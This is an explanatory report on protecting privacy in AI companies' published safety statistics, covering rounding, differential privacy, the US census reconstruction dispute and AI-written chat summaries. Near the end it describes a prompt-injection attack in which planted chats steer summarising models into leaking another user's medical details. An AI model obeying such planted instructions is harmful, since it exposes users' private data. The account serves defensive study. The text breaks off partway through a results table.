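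Percentages can also undo the protection. If the company published Q's 17 bans and said that 12% of them concerned explosives, a reader could work out that 2 did, because no other whole number out of 17 rounds to 12%.

Stats NZ has rounded census counts at random since 1981. The usual method leaves multiples of 3 unchanged and rounds any other count to the nearest multiple of 3 two times out of three, and otherwise to the next nearest. S's count of 2 would probably become 3, but might become 0. A reader who sees a 3 knows only that the true count is between 1 and 5, and a reader who sees a 0 can't be sure there were no bans. Stats NZ rounds the totals separately, so they may not match the sum of the rounded cells.

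Ranges are easier for readers to understand, but a range on one cell doesn't hide its value if the others are exact. If the table gives S as "1 to 4" and R as 9, readers can still subtract to find that S is 2. Even if both cells have ranges, with R as "5 to 9" and S as "1 to 4", a reader who knows that R + S = 11 can tell that S is at least 2. ResDAC's solution is to make one of the large cells vague too. R and S are each printed as "under 11". Readers know from the total that P, R and S add up to 57, so the company can print P as "over 36" without revealing anything more. Readers then lose the exact figure for the largest country.

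The company could also merge R and S into one row with 11 bans, which just passes the Medicare threshold. Readers learn the same sum as when the company withholds both counts, but they can no longer tell that each country had at least one ban, because all 11 could be in R. This protection works only if every publication merges the same countries. If another table combines Q and S as 19, a reader can subtract Q's 17 and find that S had 2.

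The UK Health Security Agency prefers merging cells to rounding, and withholds cells only if neither is suitable. Its *Data management in official statistics policy* explains that merging changes the presentation of the data but not the data themselves. The agency also merges across time, for example by combining three years, so that readers can't tell which year each person appeared in. It avoids randomly adding or subtracting 1, which it considers more destructive and harder to explain.

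None of these methods lets the company add up the risk from many tables. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes each count by at most 2, however many tables the company publishes. Errors of that size are far too small to protect 10,000 accounts from the reconstruction attack that Dinur and Nissim described, if the attacker has enough overlapping counts.

### Noise of a chosen strength

Differential privacy limits how much one account can affect what a company publishes. In the form used by Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, a publishing method *M* meets the limit if

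Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *O*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *O*]

for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one account, and every set *O* of possible results. The probabilities come from random choices that the method makes on purpose, and exp(ε) is 2.718… raised to the power ε. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given account in the data as without it, or the other way round.

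Suppose a neighbour knows about every other account in the table and thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a particular man's account is in it too. With ε = 1, the published table can multiply those odds by at most about 2.7, which would raise the chance to about 23%. If a newspaper report had already made the neighbour 90% sure, the table could raise that to about 96%. Unlike a threshold, added noise limits the change in the odds by the same factor whatever readers already know, so the company doesn't have to predict what they will find elsewhere.

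The simplest way to meet the limit for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is

*b* = Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one account can change the count. The chance of an error larger than *t* is exp(−*t*/*b*), so 95% of errors are smaller than about 3 × *b*. One account adds one ban, so Δ = 1, and with ε = 1 the scale is 1 and 95% of errors are within about 3.

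This works because changing the true count by 1 changes the chance of any published value by at most a factor of 2.7, the limit set by the definition. For example, publishing a 3 requires an error of 1 if S has 2 bans, but an error of 2 if S has only 1 ban. The larger error is less likely by a factor of 2.7.

An error of 3 is 7% of P's count of 46, a third of R's 9, and more than S's 2. About 7% of the time, the noise lowers S's figure to zero or below. A published figure of 3 for S is therefore very weak evidence that the company banned anyone there. The same error is only 0.0004% of the 690,000 accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2025.

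The company can add noise of scale 1 to each of the four countries' figures under a single ε, because each account belongs to only one country. It can then add up the noisy figures to get a total, and change a −1 to a 0, without weakening the guarantee. Extra columns require more noise if the same account can appear in several of them. An account that was banned, appealed and won appears in all three of Anthropic's columns on bans and appeals, so Δ is 3 and the errors grow to about 9. That is still negligible next to the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in the first half of 2026.

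### Why refusals need more noise than bans

Dwork and colleagues distinguish event-level privacy, which hides a single visit to a website, from user-level privacy, which hides everything a person did there. Event-level privacy is enough for a site where people check whether their symptoms suggest flu, because each person probably fills in the form once. A search engine needs user-level privacy because people use it repeatedly. Refusal figures probably need it too, since one user can be refused many times, while event-level privacy is probably enough for ban figures, since most users are banned only once.

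A chatbot might refuse one account once or five hundred times in a month, so there is no natural limit on how much that account can change the count. Without a limit on this change (Δ), no amount of Laplace noise is enough. The company has to impose a cap, for example by counting at most 20 refusals per account. Desfontaines (2026), in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, calls this contribution bounding. With a cap of 20 and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 20 and shifts the count by no more than about 60 in 95% of cases.

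The cap can distort the figure far more than the noise does. Suppose a model refuses 9,900 accounts once each and another 100 accounts 200 times each, for a total of 29,900 refusals. With a cap of 20 per account, the company counts 11,900. The cap removes 18,000 refusals, all from the most persistent users, while the error from the noise is about 60. A higher cap would keep more of those refusals but need more noise.

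A cap of 1 turns the statistic into the number of accounts that the model refused at least once, which is 10,000 here with an error of about 3. That number is probably more useful to many readers, but it doesn't show how hard people tried. A company might therefore also publish a count with a higher cap and split ε between the two. Child-safety reports need a cap too, because one account can lead to several reports.

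The company also has to decide whether to protect each message, each conversation or each user. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system that publishes differentially private summaries of chatbot use. The system takes at most five keywords from each conversation and skips groups of conversations whose size, after noise is added, is too small. Its guarantee covers one conversation, so a person with fifty conversations gets much weaker protection than the published ε implies. A refusal statistic that protects only single messages would have the same problem for people who send many messages.

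### What repeated release costs

When a company publishes twice about the same accounts, the two values of ε add up. If tables published in January and July each have ε = 1, an account that appears in both has a total ε of 2. The odds a reader gives to a guess about that account can then rise by a factor of about 7.4 instead of 2.7.

The company can avoid this in its weekly ban figures by counting only the first ban on each account. Each banned account then appears in only one week, so a single ε of 1 covers the whole series, and each weekly figure is accurate to within about 3.

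The model may refuse the same account every week, so each weekly refusal figure adds to that account's total ε. At ε = 1 per week, the total after a year is 52, and exp(52) is a 23-digit number, so the guarantee provides no meaningful protection. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company has to use ε = 1/52 each week. If it counts at most one refusal per account per week, the noise scale is then 52 and the errors are about 156. If it counts up to 20, the errors are about 3,100. That might be acceptable for a worldwide figure in the millions, but it would hide almost anything that happened in a small country.

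Publishing less often makes the errors much smaller. With two reports a year, each counting at most 20 refusals per account, the errors are about 120.

Suppose the company wants to publish a weekly running total of the accounts it has banned this year. A ban in the first week raises all 52 totals, so adding separate noise to each would again produce errors of about 156.

Dwork and colleagues reduced this problem with a counter based on a tree, and Chan, Shi and Song's *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (2010) presented another in the same year. For an eight-week series, the company keeps noisy counts for each single week, for weeks 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, for weeks 1–4 and 5–8, and for all eight. To get the total after week 7, it adds three of these (weeks 1–4, weeks 5–6 and week 7) instead of seven weekly figures. A ban in week 3 affects only four of the stored counts: week 3,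 weeks 3–4, weeks 1–4 and weeks 1–8. *Concurrent Shuffle Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2023) explains that, in general, the number of counts added for a total and the number affected by one ban both grow with the logarithm of the number of periods, so doubling the length of the series adds only one level to the tree.

Dwork and colleagues published a slightly different version, designed to also protect people if somebody seizes the counter's memory, for instance under a subpoena. Each published total includes 1 + log₂*T* pieces of noise, each of scale (1 + log₂*T*)/ε, where *T* is the number of periods. For weekly totals over a year, with *T* rounded up to 64 and ε = 1, each total includes seven pieces of noise of scale 7, and 95% of errors are within about 51.

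That is a third of 156, but the company could get a more accurate total without a tree by publishing a noisy count of new bans each week and adding these up. The errors partly cancel, so after 52 weeks the total is within about 20 of the true count. By this comparison, the tree becomes more accurate only after roughly 1,700 periods, which is more than thirty years of weekly figures. The tree would be worthwhile for a public counter that updates every minute. After two years, its error would be about 270, compared with about 2,800 for the simple sum.

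Researchers are unlikely to find a method with much slower growth in the error. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that, under the definition above, the largest error in the series must grow at least in proportion to (log *n*)²/ε, where *n* is the number of periods. The tree already achieves this rate. The limit applies even if the company has all the data before it publishes anything. Because the limit describes growth over long series, a simple sum can still be more accurate over one year.

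The proof assumes that each person contributes at most one event. Dwork and colleagues' tree counter similarly protects single events, so it helps with bans but does little for an account whose requests the model refuses every week. In *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy*, Dong, Luo and Yi say that protecting a user's whole history is a much stronger requirement, and that the 2010 methods that did so had weak accuracy guarantees.

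### Where noise falls short

The guarantee so far covers a single account, but a person harmed by exposure may have several. If the 2 bans in S belong to one person, the effective ε for that person is 2. For someone with ten banned accounts it is 10, and a reader's odds could rise by a factor of about 22,000. A company that has already linked a person's accounts to close them could count them as one, but it can't do this for accounts it failed to link. A careful misuser will try to keep their accounts separate.

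Noise also fails if readers can get several independently noised versions of the same figure. If an online dashboard adds new noise to S's count every time the page loads, a reader who loads it 100 times and averages the results will be within about 0.3 of the true count, which is enough to identify it as 2. Drawing the noise once and reusing it prevents this, but if the company also reuses it in the corrected edition, the noisy total rises by exactly 1 and the extra account is visible again.

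For its random rounding, Stats NZ gives every record a permanent random number, adds up the numbers for all the records in a cell, and uses the sum to decide how to round. The same group of people always gets the same result, so averaging repeated results doesn't help a reader recover the true count. If one person joins the group, the sum changes, and the direction of the rounding may change too. However, the method has no ε, so it sets no formal limit on what a reader could learn from many overlapping tables.

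Noise obscures rare but serious categories the most. Suppose weapons-related bans in S rise from 2 in one quarter to 6 in the next. With ε = 1, the difference between two noisy counts can be off by about 4, so readers couldn't tell this threefold increase from chance, although a regulator would want to know about it. Better mathematics can do little to reduce this error. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a result about running totals with very few events, which implies that even the best method's error can be about as large as the count itself, so a company would do roughly as well by publishing zero every time. It could instead combine counts from many countries, which would hide where the increase happened, or from a full year, which would show it late.

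Finally, nobody has established which value of ε is safe. Dwork and colleagues called the choice "a social question" and had in mind values such as 0.01, 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 and 1.1). The consequences for one ban count differ enormously:

| ε | 95% of errors are within | A neighbour's 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 11% |
| ln 2 | 4.3 | 18% |
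| 1 | 3 | 23% |
| ln 3 | 2.7 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 99.96% |

At 0.1 the noise could reduce P's 46 by more than half, and at 10 it hardly protects S, yet a company could truthfully call both tables differentially private. NIST, the US standards agency, has acknowledged that such claims are hard to compare because standards are lacking. It published Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, to help organisations assess them. Desfontaines reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned adding noise to the Census Bureau's statistics.

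## What does the US census dispute show about noise in official figures?

The 2020 census was the first US census to use differential privacy. The ban of June 2026 followed years of argument about whether that had been necessary. Both sides estimated how much an attacker could learn from the older tables and how much the noise reduced accuracy. AI companies can use much of this evidence, but their figures differ from a census in several ways that change the conclusions.

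### Swapped households

In 1980 the Census Bureau protected people by withholding small counts. This left gaps in the figures for small areas, which states need to draw voting districts, so the Bureau turned to swapping for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses. Swapping exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. For example, the only Korean family in a village might be counted in the next village, and a family of the same size from that village counted in its place. A reader who sees one Korean family in a village's figures then can't be sure that the family lives in that village.

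The Bureau aimed the swaps at households that stood out. After the 2010 swaps, 96.4% of people's records still matched the original answers on sex, age group, race, ethnicity and census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74% matched.

The Bureau treated the swapped file as confidential. It released individual records only for a 10% sample, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. But it published tables about everybody, down to blocks with a single resident, because it assumed that combining people into totals protected them well enough.

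### Rebuilding the records from the tables

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They all worked for the Bureau or its contractors during the research. They tried to recover the swapped file from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables.

For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, a person can work out a resident's complete record without a computer by combining three census tables, none of which contains the whole record. One table shows a single resident, who is White. Another shows that the block's White population is one man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows no Hispanic residents.

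For larger blocks, the researchers wrote each published count as an equation about how many people of each kind lived there, then used software to find whole numbers that satisfied all the equations. A second program calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution. An outsider could run the same check on public data and learn which blocks had been reconstructed exactly. Without two tables on race, the share of blocks with only one solution fell to 65%, so those tables exposed another 14.3 million people.

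Nationwide, the rebuilt records matched the original census answers for 91.9% of people when ages were grouped into ranges, and for 46.6% when exact age had to match.

The rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers linked them to commercial files that listed names, addresses, sex and birth dates. Where block, sex and age agreed, they attached the race and ethnicity from the rebuilt record to the name, then checked the result against the person's real answers. They made 166 million links and got 68 million right, or 41%. The commercial files were poor, with only 37% of entries matching the census on person, block, sex and age group. With accurate names, addresses and ages, they made 268 million links and got 208 million right, or 78%.

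In 2021, the Bureau had reported lower figures from an earlier version of the experiment, with about 52 million correct links using commercial data and 179 million using accurate data. The Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

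### How much of this was luck?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never calculated how many matches to expect by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people, then drew random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. Assuming that everyone has their block's most common race and ethnicity is correct for 77.8% of people, so guessing should match all four traits in about 0.526 × 0.778 = 40.9% of cases, compared with the Bureau's match rate at the time of 46.48%.

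Ruggles and Van Riper also had a good argument from one of the Bureau's own tests. The Bureau swapped half of all households, far more than in any real census, and the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that even extreme swapping fails to protect people. Ruggles and Van Riper thought it more likely that most of the matches had been luck, in which case swapping would have little effect on the match rate.

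Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation counts matches too generously. If the guesses for a block include two women aged 34 and only one lives there, Ruggles and Van Riper would count both guesses as correct, while the Bureau lets each real person match only once. But the Bureau's later results confirm much of the criticism. Someone with the commercial files would be right 45.9% of the time by giving everybody the most common race and ethnicity in their block, compared with 41.2% using the reconstruction.

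The guesser does well because most people resemble their neighbours. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, the guess is right for nine people and wrong for the only one whose answer can't be inferred from the neighbours. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people who differed from the majority in their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. For these people, the attack with commercial data was right 95% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing the most common answer and 21% for guessing at random in proportion to the block's make-up.

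I think this settles the main point, although the group is small. The attack correctly linked 560,000 people in the group (about 0.2% of the population) using commercial data, and 2.3 million using accurate data. An attacker can pick out most of these people in advance, because the public tables show which blocks have only one solution and who is unusual in them. Ruggles had argued in a reply to a critic that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the rebuilt data were wrong. That argument is less convincing if the investigator knows which parts of the data are right.

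Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would give people different identities. The number of possible reconstructions for the whole country is enormous, but Abowd and colleagues found that no two can differ in more than 20.1% of records when age is grouped, and that for 97 million people they can't differ at all.

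The harm the attack could do is harder to judge. Ruggles and Van Riper note that much of the information the census collects isn't very sensitive and that outsiders can often find it in property or voter records. Abowd and colleagues answer that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows, though they didn't test it on those answers.

### Noise from the nation down to the block

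The 2020 system added noise to counts at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. According to *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, the tables within one level got the same amount of noise, so small counts changed proportionally more than large ones. The system then adjusted the noisy counts so that none were negative and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones. It left some totals exact, including each state's population, which determines its seats in Congress and its electoral votes.

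The Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for the tables used in redistricting. Taken at face value, this hardly limits what a reader can learn, since it lets their odds on a guess rise by a factor of more than 300 million.

But the total ε makes the protection look weaker than it is. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) traces how the Bureau calculated it. The Bureau measured its protection with a variant of differential privacy, converted the result for each part to ε and added up the rounded values. The conversion discards much of the information in the original guarantee.

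Terada and colleagues instead imagine an attacker trying to tell apart two versions of the census that differ in one record. If the attacker accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the original guarantee is as strong as an ordinary ε of about 4.25. Their formula implies that the attacker would then detect a real difference at most 70% of the time. At a 5% false alarm rate, the equivalent ε is about 2.94 and that limit rises to about 95%. The guarantee is still weak, but it covers the worst case.

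The better evidence for the 2020 system comes from running it on the 2010 data and repeating the attack. The next table shows the results for the vulnerable group described above when the attack uses commercial data.

| Protection | Links attempted | Links right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 723,000 | 710,000 | 98% |
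| Swapping 50% of homes | 485,000 | 371,000 | 76% |
| The 2020 system | 193,000 | 42,000 | 22% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block | 649,000 | 136,000 | 21% |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker does about as well as someone guessing. Swapping half of all homes protects people far less and, on most measures, produces much less accurate tables.

The protection made figures for the smallest places less accurate. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the records from the 2020 system agreed with the original answers, compared with 74% after the 2010 swapping. Many of these errors cancel out over a whole county, but that doesn't help someone who needs figures for one hamlet.

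### Voting districts and the Alabama lawsuit

States build districts out of those small areas. Most states draw congressional districts whose populations differ by no more than one person, according to Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*. They tested two trial versions of the system by simulating large numbers of district maps. The average voting precinct's population count was off by 18 people in the version with ε = 12.2 and by 33 in the version with ε = 4.5. In many cases, districts that looked equal in the noisy data had population differences several times as large in the original data.

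Kenny and colleagues also found a systematic error, which they attributed to the correction step. The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but changing negative counts to zero adds people to nearly empty categories. If the total for the larger area is fixed, other counts must fall to compensate. In the trial data, these transfers made areas look less varied by race and party than they were. When the researchers used the trial data to re-examine a voting rights case about a school board in East Ramapo, New York, they predicted too few minority voters and found fewer majority-minority districts.

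The Bureau responded by raising ε and changing the correction, which it said reduced the overall error for larger areas but increased it for blocks. Researchers still disagreed about the effects. *Census TopDown* (2022) examined reconstructed data for Texas and found that the new method did not threaten efforts to draw reasonably equal districts or detect racially polarised voting. But *Equitable differential privacy* reports that later work by Kenny's group found that the final settings also produced biases, mainly because the Bureau had set its accuracy targets for areas other than voting districts.

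Alabama sued the Commerce Department and the Census Bureau in March 2021 to block the use of differential privacy, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) recounts. The suit didn't stop the Bureau from releasing the noisy redistricting data that August. Before the suit, the Bureau had explained its reconstruction experiment only in tweets and slides, but Abowd filed a much fuller description with the court. Ruggles and Van Riper used that description to calculate their comparison with chance.

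People were angry partly because the noise was so visible. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) explains that people had treated census counts as facts, and that redistricting and funding formulas don't fully allow for errors of any kind. It also says the new method reduced accuracy less than swapping did. Desfontaines disagrees and writes that the errors became larger as well as more visible. Which method is more accurate probably depends on the size of the area, but swapping had also put errors into the tables for decades without causing similar anger.

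### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*. Under the order, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may not add noise to any product. They should prefer coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat the product's accuracy or usefulness.

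The ban covers more than differential privacy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. New Zealand's random rounding would probably be forbidden too, but ordinary rounding to the nearest 5 would be allowed.

The order gives accuracy as the department's main reason, and the Bureau adds that noise had made people trust the statistics less. Supporters also argue that the old approach hurt the communities it was meant to protect. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) quotes an unnamed Bureau official who told a statistics conference in August that small groups are the hardest to protect and "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". The 8% agreement in the smallest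 blocks supports that complaint. But coarsening usually avoids errors for such places only by merging them into larger ones, which leaves them without figures of their own.

Talking Points Memo also reports that right-wing groups, some with ties to senior White House officials, had long campaigned against these methods. Officials at the conference denied that the order had political aims.

The best-known effect so far is a delay in publishing results from the American Community Survey, which provides annual local figures on poverty and health insurance. On 4 August the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) announced that the one-year estimates for 2025 had no release date while it looked for methods that comply with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the delay a direct result of the order and asked the Commerce Secretary to resolve it. The Coalition on Human Needs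 wrote in *Heads Up* that the Bureau apparently hoped to publish later in the year.

The Bureau expects to move the survey fully to the new methods by 2029, and it plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. It is looking for another way to protect its local business statistics. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't change. Nor will figures it has already published, including the 2020 census.

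Accounts of the August conference differ on how much data will be withdrawn. According to attendees' notes used by Talking Points Memo, officials confirmed that they would withdraw entire data sets. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any data products. Both accounts could be true if a product keeps its name but loses many of its tables.

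The Association of Public Data Users (APDU), one of the objectors, expects the order to result in less privacy, less usable data, or both. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) argues that the order keeps the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality but removes most of the ways to meet it, and that rounding is often less accurate than the newer methods. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county figures may be hard to publish. According to APDU, critics of the 2020 method share these worries. They had complained that the noise was too strong or badly corrected, and dropping tables doesn't fix either problem.

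The Bureau's own experiments show that the order leaves it few options. Abowd and colleagues applied the suppression rules of 1980 to the 2010 redistricting tables and found that they would blank up to 84% of the cells and remove up to 88% of the block-level tables. Even then, the Bureau would have no proof that the records of unusual people were safe from reconstruction, because the 1980 rules didn't withhold the extra cells needed to stop attackers from calculating the blanked ones by subtraction.

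The order was still in place in October 2026, and no change to it seems to have been announced since. Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, listed other proposals for the 2030 census that the White House budget office was then reviewing, including a citizenship question and a rollback of the standards for race and ethnicity data. If the census asks about citizenship, rebuilding individual records could do more harm than it could in 2010.

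### What carries over to AI safety figures

Being in a table of weapons-related bans is damaging in itself, unlike being in a compulsory census, so a company should test whether its tables reveal who is in them. Suppose a town has 10,000 users and the company has banned 2 of them. Someone who guesses that nobody is banned is correct for 99.98% of users. An attack that identifies both banned users raises this to 100%, a gain of only 0.02 percentage points. A company that reported only overall accuracy, as in the first round of the census argument, could therefore conclude that its tables were safe when they exposed everyone in them. It should instead measure how often an attacker who names someone as banned is right, and compare that with what the attacker could have guessed if that person's ban were not in the table.

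The census must publish figures for very small areas because states don't know in advance where the new district lines will run. No law on redistricting or local funding depends on local counts of banned accounts. Coarsening, the method the order prefers, therefore sacrifices much less useful detail in AI companies' figures than in the census. A company can publish bans by continent and year and still tell parents and researchers most of what they want to know, although regulators would lose some detail they would like.

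Companies can also skip the correction that caused problems in the redistricting data. Suppose a company adds noise with ε = 1 to the ban counts of 100 countries that had no bans, then changes every negative result to zero. Each country gains half a ban on average, so the table shows about 50 bans that never happened. The company can avoid this by printing the negative numbers with an explanation, or by publishing a separate noisy total that doesn't match the sum of the rows. The Bureau couldn't easily do either, because states need population counts that add up.

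In another respect, AI figures are harder to protect than census figures, because an attacker can open ten accounts but can't easily add ten people to a census block. Suppose a company withholds counts from 1 to 10. An attacker registers ten accounts in a small country, gets them all banned for weapons-related requests and waits for the next report. If the company also banned 2 real users there, it publishes 12, and the attacker subtracts 10. If the count is withheld, the attacker learns that no real users were banned. Merging the country with larger neighbours makes this attack much less useful. Adding noise also works, because when ε = 1 the attacker learns the real count only to within about 3.

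The Bureau also has the advantage of publishing a census only once a decade, and it can plan the main tables together. AI companies publish every few months and may add a breakdown whenever a regulator or journalist asks for one. The two race tables that exposed 14.3 million people show how much a small addition can increase exposure when the other tables are already public.

The Bureau's ε of 19.61 isn't a useful precedent either, because the Bureau spread it over six levels of geography and many tables. If a company used all of it on one table of bans by country, 95% of the errors would be smaller than 0.2, and anybody could recover the true counts by rounding to the nearest whole number. A company that cites the census to justify a high ε would need to say how many figures that ε covers.

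The Census Bureau introduced visible noise into a series that people had treated as exact for generations. AI companies have published statistics for only a few years, and many of their totals are already rounded. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could state the size of any noise next to each figure before readers get used to exact ones.

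## Can AI-written summaries of users' chats be published safely?

Ban counts reveal little about what people ask chatbots to do. To find out, several AI companies have models read large samples of chats and write short descriptions of what groups of users wanted, such as "Users asked for help writing fake invoices". These descriptions are more informative than counts, but they can also reveal more about the users, and companies can't protect those users by rounding, as they can with counts.

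### From a chat to a published sentence

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), now called Anthropic Insights. Suppose a woman asks Claude about her brother Tom, who is 34, has epilepsy and keeps feeling dizzy.

1. A small, cheap model reads the chat and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other personal details. It might write that the user asked whether a relative with epilepsy should see a doctor about dizziness.
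2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts similar answers into groups.
3. Clio drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group (50 in the 2024 version) and writes a short title and a two-sentence description. Its instructions also forbid private details.
5. A final model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those graded 1 or 2. A 1 means the text could identify a person, and a 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community. A 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, is acceptable.

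Tamkin and colleagues wrote that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free-form text, so they combined several imperfect privacy safeguards so that some might catch what others missed. They acknowledged that all the safeguards might fail on the same chat.

Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio to look for misuse, but without the minimum group sizes or the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. To publish anything found this way, Anthropic would have to rerun the analysis with the protections on.

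### Tests for accidental leaks

For the 2024 paper, Anthropic had the grading model check 5,000 Claude conversations at three stages. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw chats and 1.5% of the first-stage descriptions. None of the final group descriptions scored 3 or below.

These figures depend on the grader, which correctly classified 98% of the 1,237 examples Tamkin and colleagues tested it on. They made the bad examples by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into clean descriptions. The test therefore shows that the grader can spot an address, but it is weaker evidence that the grader can spot combinations of ordinary details that might identify someone. It also didn't include anyone trying to fool the system.

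*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) examined the simpler danger that a summary copies text straight from a chat. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial chats, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases in many of them, and grouped the chats by topic. When the summaries quoted examples from each group, they leaked only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, or about 3%. But 50 of the 52 groups with planted strings leaked at least one, so almost every summary in the report would have exposed somebody, even though the risk to any one user was small.

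Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 chats and used software to delete text that looked like contact details. The leaks stopped, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The test was easier to pass because the software also searched for patterns resembling the planted strings. Mehta points out that the software can't recognise a person described in ordinary words. Both protections were applied together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed.

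Clio's models paraphrase chats, which should prevent most copying of this kind. In 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders Clio's output, which made it clearer whether paraphrasing prevents all such copying.

### The August 2026 pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions to be answered with Clio, using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, a programming tool. The pilot left out business customers.

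The researchers never saw the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of a million chats with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic's staff read all the group descriptions before release and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, including those that revealed ways around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic published the rest for anyone to download.

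The researchers learned things they couldn't easily have learned from public datasets, which contain more casual chats. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affected others or would be hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

Before the release, Anthropic also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the data. Anthropic gave the researchers two weeks, the group descriptions, a list of the harms it wanted to prevent, and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They couldn't re-identify anyone, but they linked one description to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the description contained phrases distinctive to that project.

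Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, because many unrelated people use the project and the link doesn't identify any of them. But it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, change how Clio writes descriptions, and try Imperial's method on future data before releasing it.

The harm here was slight, but the distinctive wording got through both rounds of summarising, the automated check and the human review. The minimum group size didn't stop it, probably because the same wording appeared in many people's chats. Someone could deliberately create the same repetition to get particular text into a summary. Imperial's team didn't test this because it worked only from the finished descriptions.

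### How planted chats can expose someone else's

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built the following attack. Suppose an attacker knows Tom's age and sex, knows that he gets dizzy, and wants to find out his diagnosis. The attacker opens some accounts and sends many chats about a patient who matches these details.

Clio may group the planted chats with the sister's chat about Tom because they resemble it. The planted chats also contain instructions to the models that will process them, a technique called prompt injection. These instructions are designed to carry over into the first model's description and get the second model to include the patient's medical history in its summary.

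If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker sends 49. Clio then publishes a description of the group only if the sister's chat joins it and brings the total to 50. The attacker can thus use a rule meant to protect people in small groups to find out whether somebody else's chat joined the group.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio. Claude wrote 100 medical chats from synthetic patient records covering 47 diseases, and the researchers attacked them one at a time, mixing each with 1,000 chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, had a list of the possible diseases, and could decline to answer when the published descriptions didn't give a clear result.

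They repeated the experiment with four families of models running Clio. In another round, they used new target chats and gave the attacker five symptoms. They also tried disguising the attack so that the group description looked like a harmless request unrelated to any patient.

| Models running Clio | Diseases named, one symptom known | Of those, correct | Diseases named, five symptoms known | The same, disguised |
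|---|---|---|---|---|
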